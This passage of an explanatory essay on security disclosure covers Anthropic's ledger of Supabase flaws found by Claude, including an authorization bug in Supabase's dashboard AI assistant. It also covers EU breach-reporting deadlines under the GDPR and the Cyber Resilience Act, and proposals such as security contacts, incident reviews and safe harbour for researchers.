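Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its Claude models have found in other organizations' software. One entry, *ANT-2026-Y9HESEM8 · supabase/supabase*, describes a flaw in the AI assistant in Supabase's dashboard. The assistant checked whether an organization allowed it to share data with OpenAI, but not whether the project it was reading belonged to that organization. Someone who belonged to two organizations could therefore make it send a project's data to OpenAI even if the project's owner had refused. The fix makes the server check who owns the project.

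Anthropic sent the report on May 15, 2026. Supabase released a patch 86 days later, on August 9, and Anthropic published the details on August 18. In May, Anthropic had recorded a hash of the report, a fingerprint that doesn't reveal the contents. Anyone can now check that the published report matches the hash, which proves that Anthropic did not rewrite it afterwards, but not that the flaw was real or serious. Claude rated the severity medium, the maintainer's rating is blank, and Anthropic had not tested the flaw on running software when it wrote the report. Supabase's decision to change the code is better evidence that the problem was real.

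The ledger has at least two more Supabase entries. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-AM0R21ZY · supabase/supabase* describes a limit on the same assistant that only the browser enforced. The first entry also mentions this problem, so counting entries would overstate the number of separate flaws. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BTRNT5A3 · supabase/supabase* describes a form that let the visitor's browser choose settings the server should have chosen. In all three, the server trusted the browser too much, which is also a common mistake in vibe-coded applications.

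An AI developer saves maintainers some work if it checks its model's findings before sending them, as Anthropic says its security team does, but most people who use AI to look for flaws in someone else's code have no such team.

### Legal deadlines

European law adds deadlines that do not depend on an agreement between the researcher and the company:

| Law | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Who must hear about it |
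| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after the owner becomes aware of it, where feasible | The data-protection authority |
| GDPR | A breach likely to put people at high risk | Without undue delay | The people affected |
| Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident affecting a product's security | Early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours | The national incident-response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency |

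The Cyber Resilience Act also requires a final report. For an exploited vulnerability, it is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available, and for a severe incident, within a month after the fuller notice.

A researcher's email about a flaw can start the 72 hours that the GDPR gives an app's owner to report a breach to the regulator. Someone who reads a sample of customers' records to prove a flaw has accessed them without permission, so the owner may have a breach to report even if no criminal found the database. The owner then has to judge the risk, which is difficult without logs that show who else read the data. A company that stores the data on the owner's behalf must tell the owner about a breach without undue delay. An app builder that hosts the owner's database may therefore already have a legal duty to pass on some researchers' warnings.

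The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties, in force since September, also apply to products already on the market. They cover fewer of these cases, because the act leaves out most ordinary websites and counts a vulnerability as exploited only if reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor used it. A good-faith report like Palmer's would not be enough. Micro and small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

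In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting breaches to authorities from 72 hours to 96, and requiring those reports only for breaches likely to cause a high risk to people. It also proposed a single place to file reports under several EU laws. The 72-hour deadline applies until such a change becomes law. The higher threshold could matter more than the extra day, since organisations might no longer report many leaks of names and email addresses to a regulator.

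### What would make reporting work better

**A working security contact** is the easiest improvement. Websites can already publish one in a standard file called security.txt. An app builder could add the file to every application it publishes and forward messages to the owner, then to its own security team if the owner doesn't answer within a few days. But a contact is of little use if the people reading the messages cannot recognize a security report. Khan's ticket reached Lovable but led to no action at first.

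Notices sent through the platform would do more to protect exposed databases, because they can reach thousands of owners at once. Builders could publish how many notices they send and how many of the exposures are gone a month later, since the number sent doesn't measure whether owners read the notices or acted on them.

Public incident reviews would help after a fault in the builder itself. A useful review would cover when the exposure began, how many projects it affected, whether the company could detect earlier access from its logs, and whom the company had told. Without one, the public record depends on news reports. For example, OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026), an incident database entry, has an AI-generated summary that describes unauthorized access to chats, source code and customer records from thousands of projects. Lovable had admitted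 only to exposing the chats by mistake, and a reader cannot tell from the summary which parts the company disputed.

A review can embarrass a company and help people sue it, so companies have reason to leave out the worst details. Regulators or large customers could require a review after a serious exposure. A hobbyist with 40 users would only need to send them a short email.

**Safe harbour** is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow stated rules, such as reading as few records as possible and deleting any copies. It matters because proving a flaw can look like an attack. For example, Palmer added a record to Linkable's database, and Wiz edited a live Moltbook post. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers, but that policy does not prevent private lawsuits or bind other countries.

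An app builder's promise not to take legal action against researchers binds only the builder, but the exposed data belongs to its customers and their users. The builder could extend the protection by requiring customers to accept good-faith testing before they publish an app. It would have to set narrow limits on that testing, because the people whose records a researcher reads never agreed to it.
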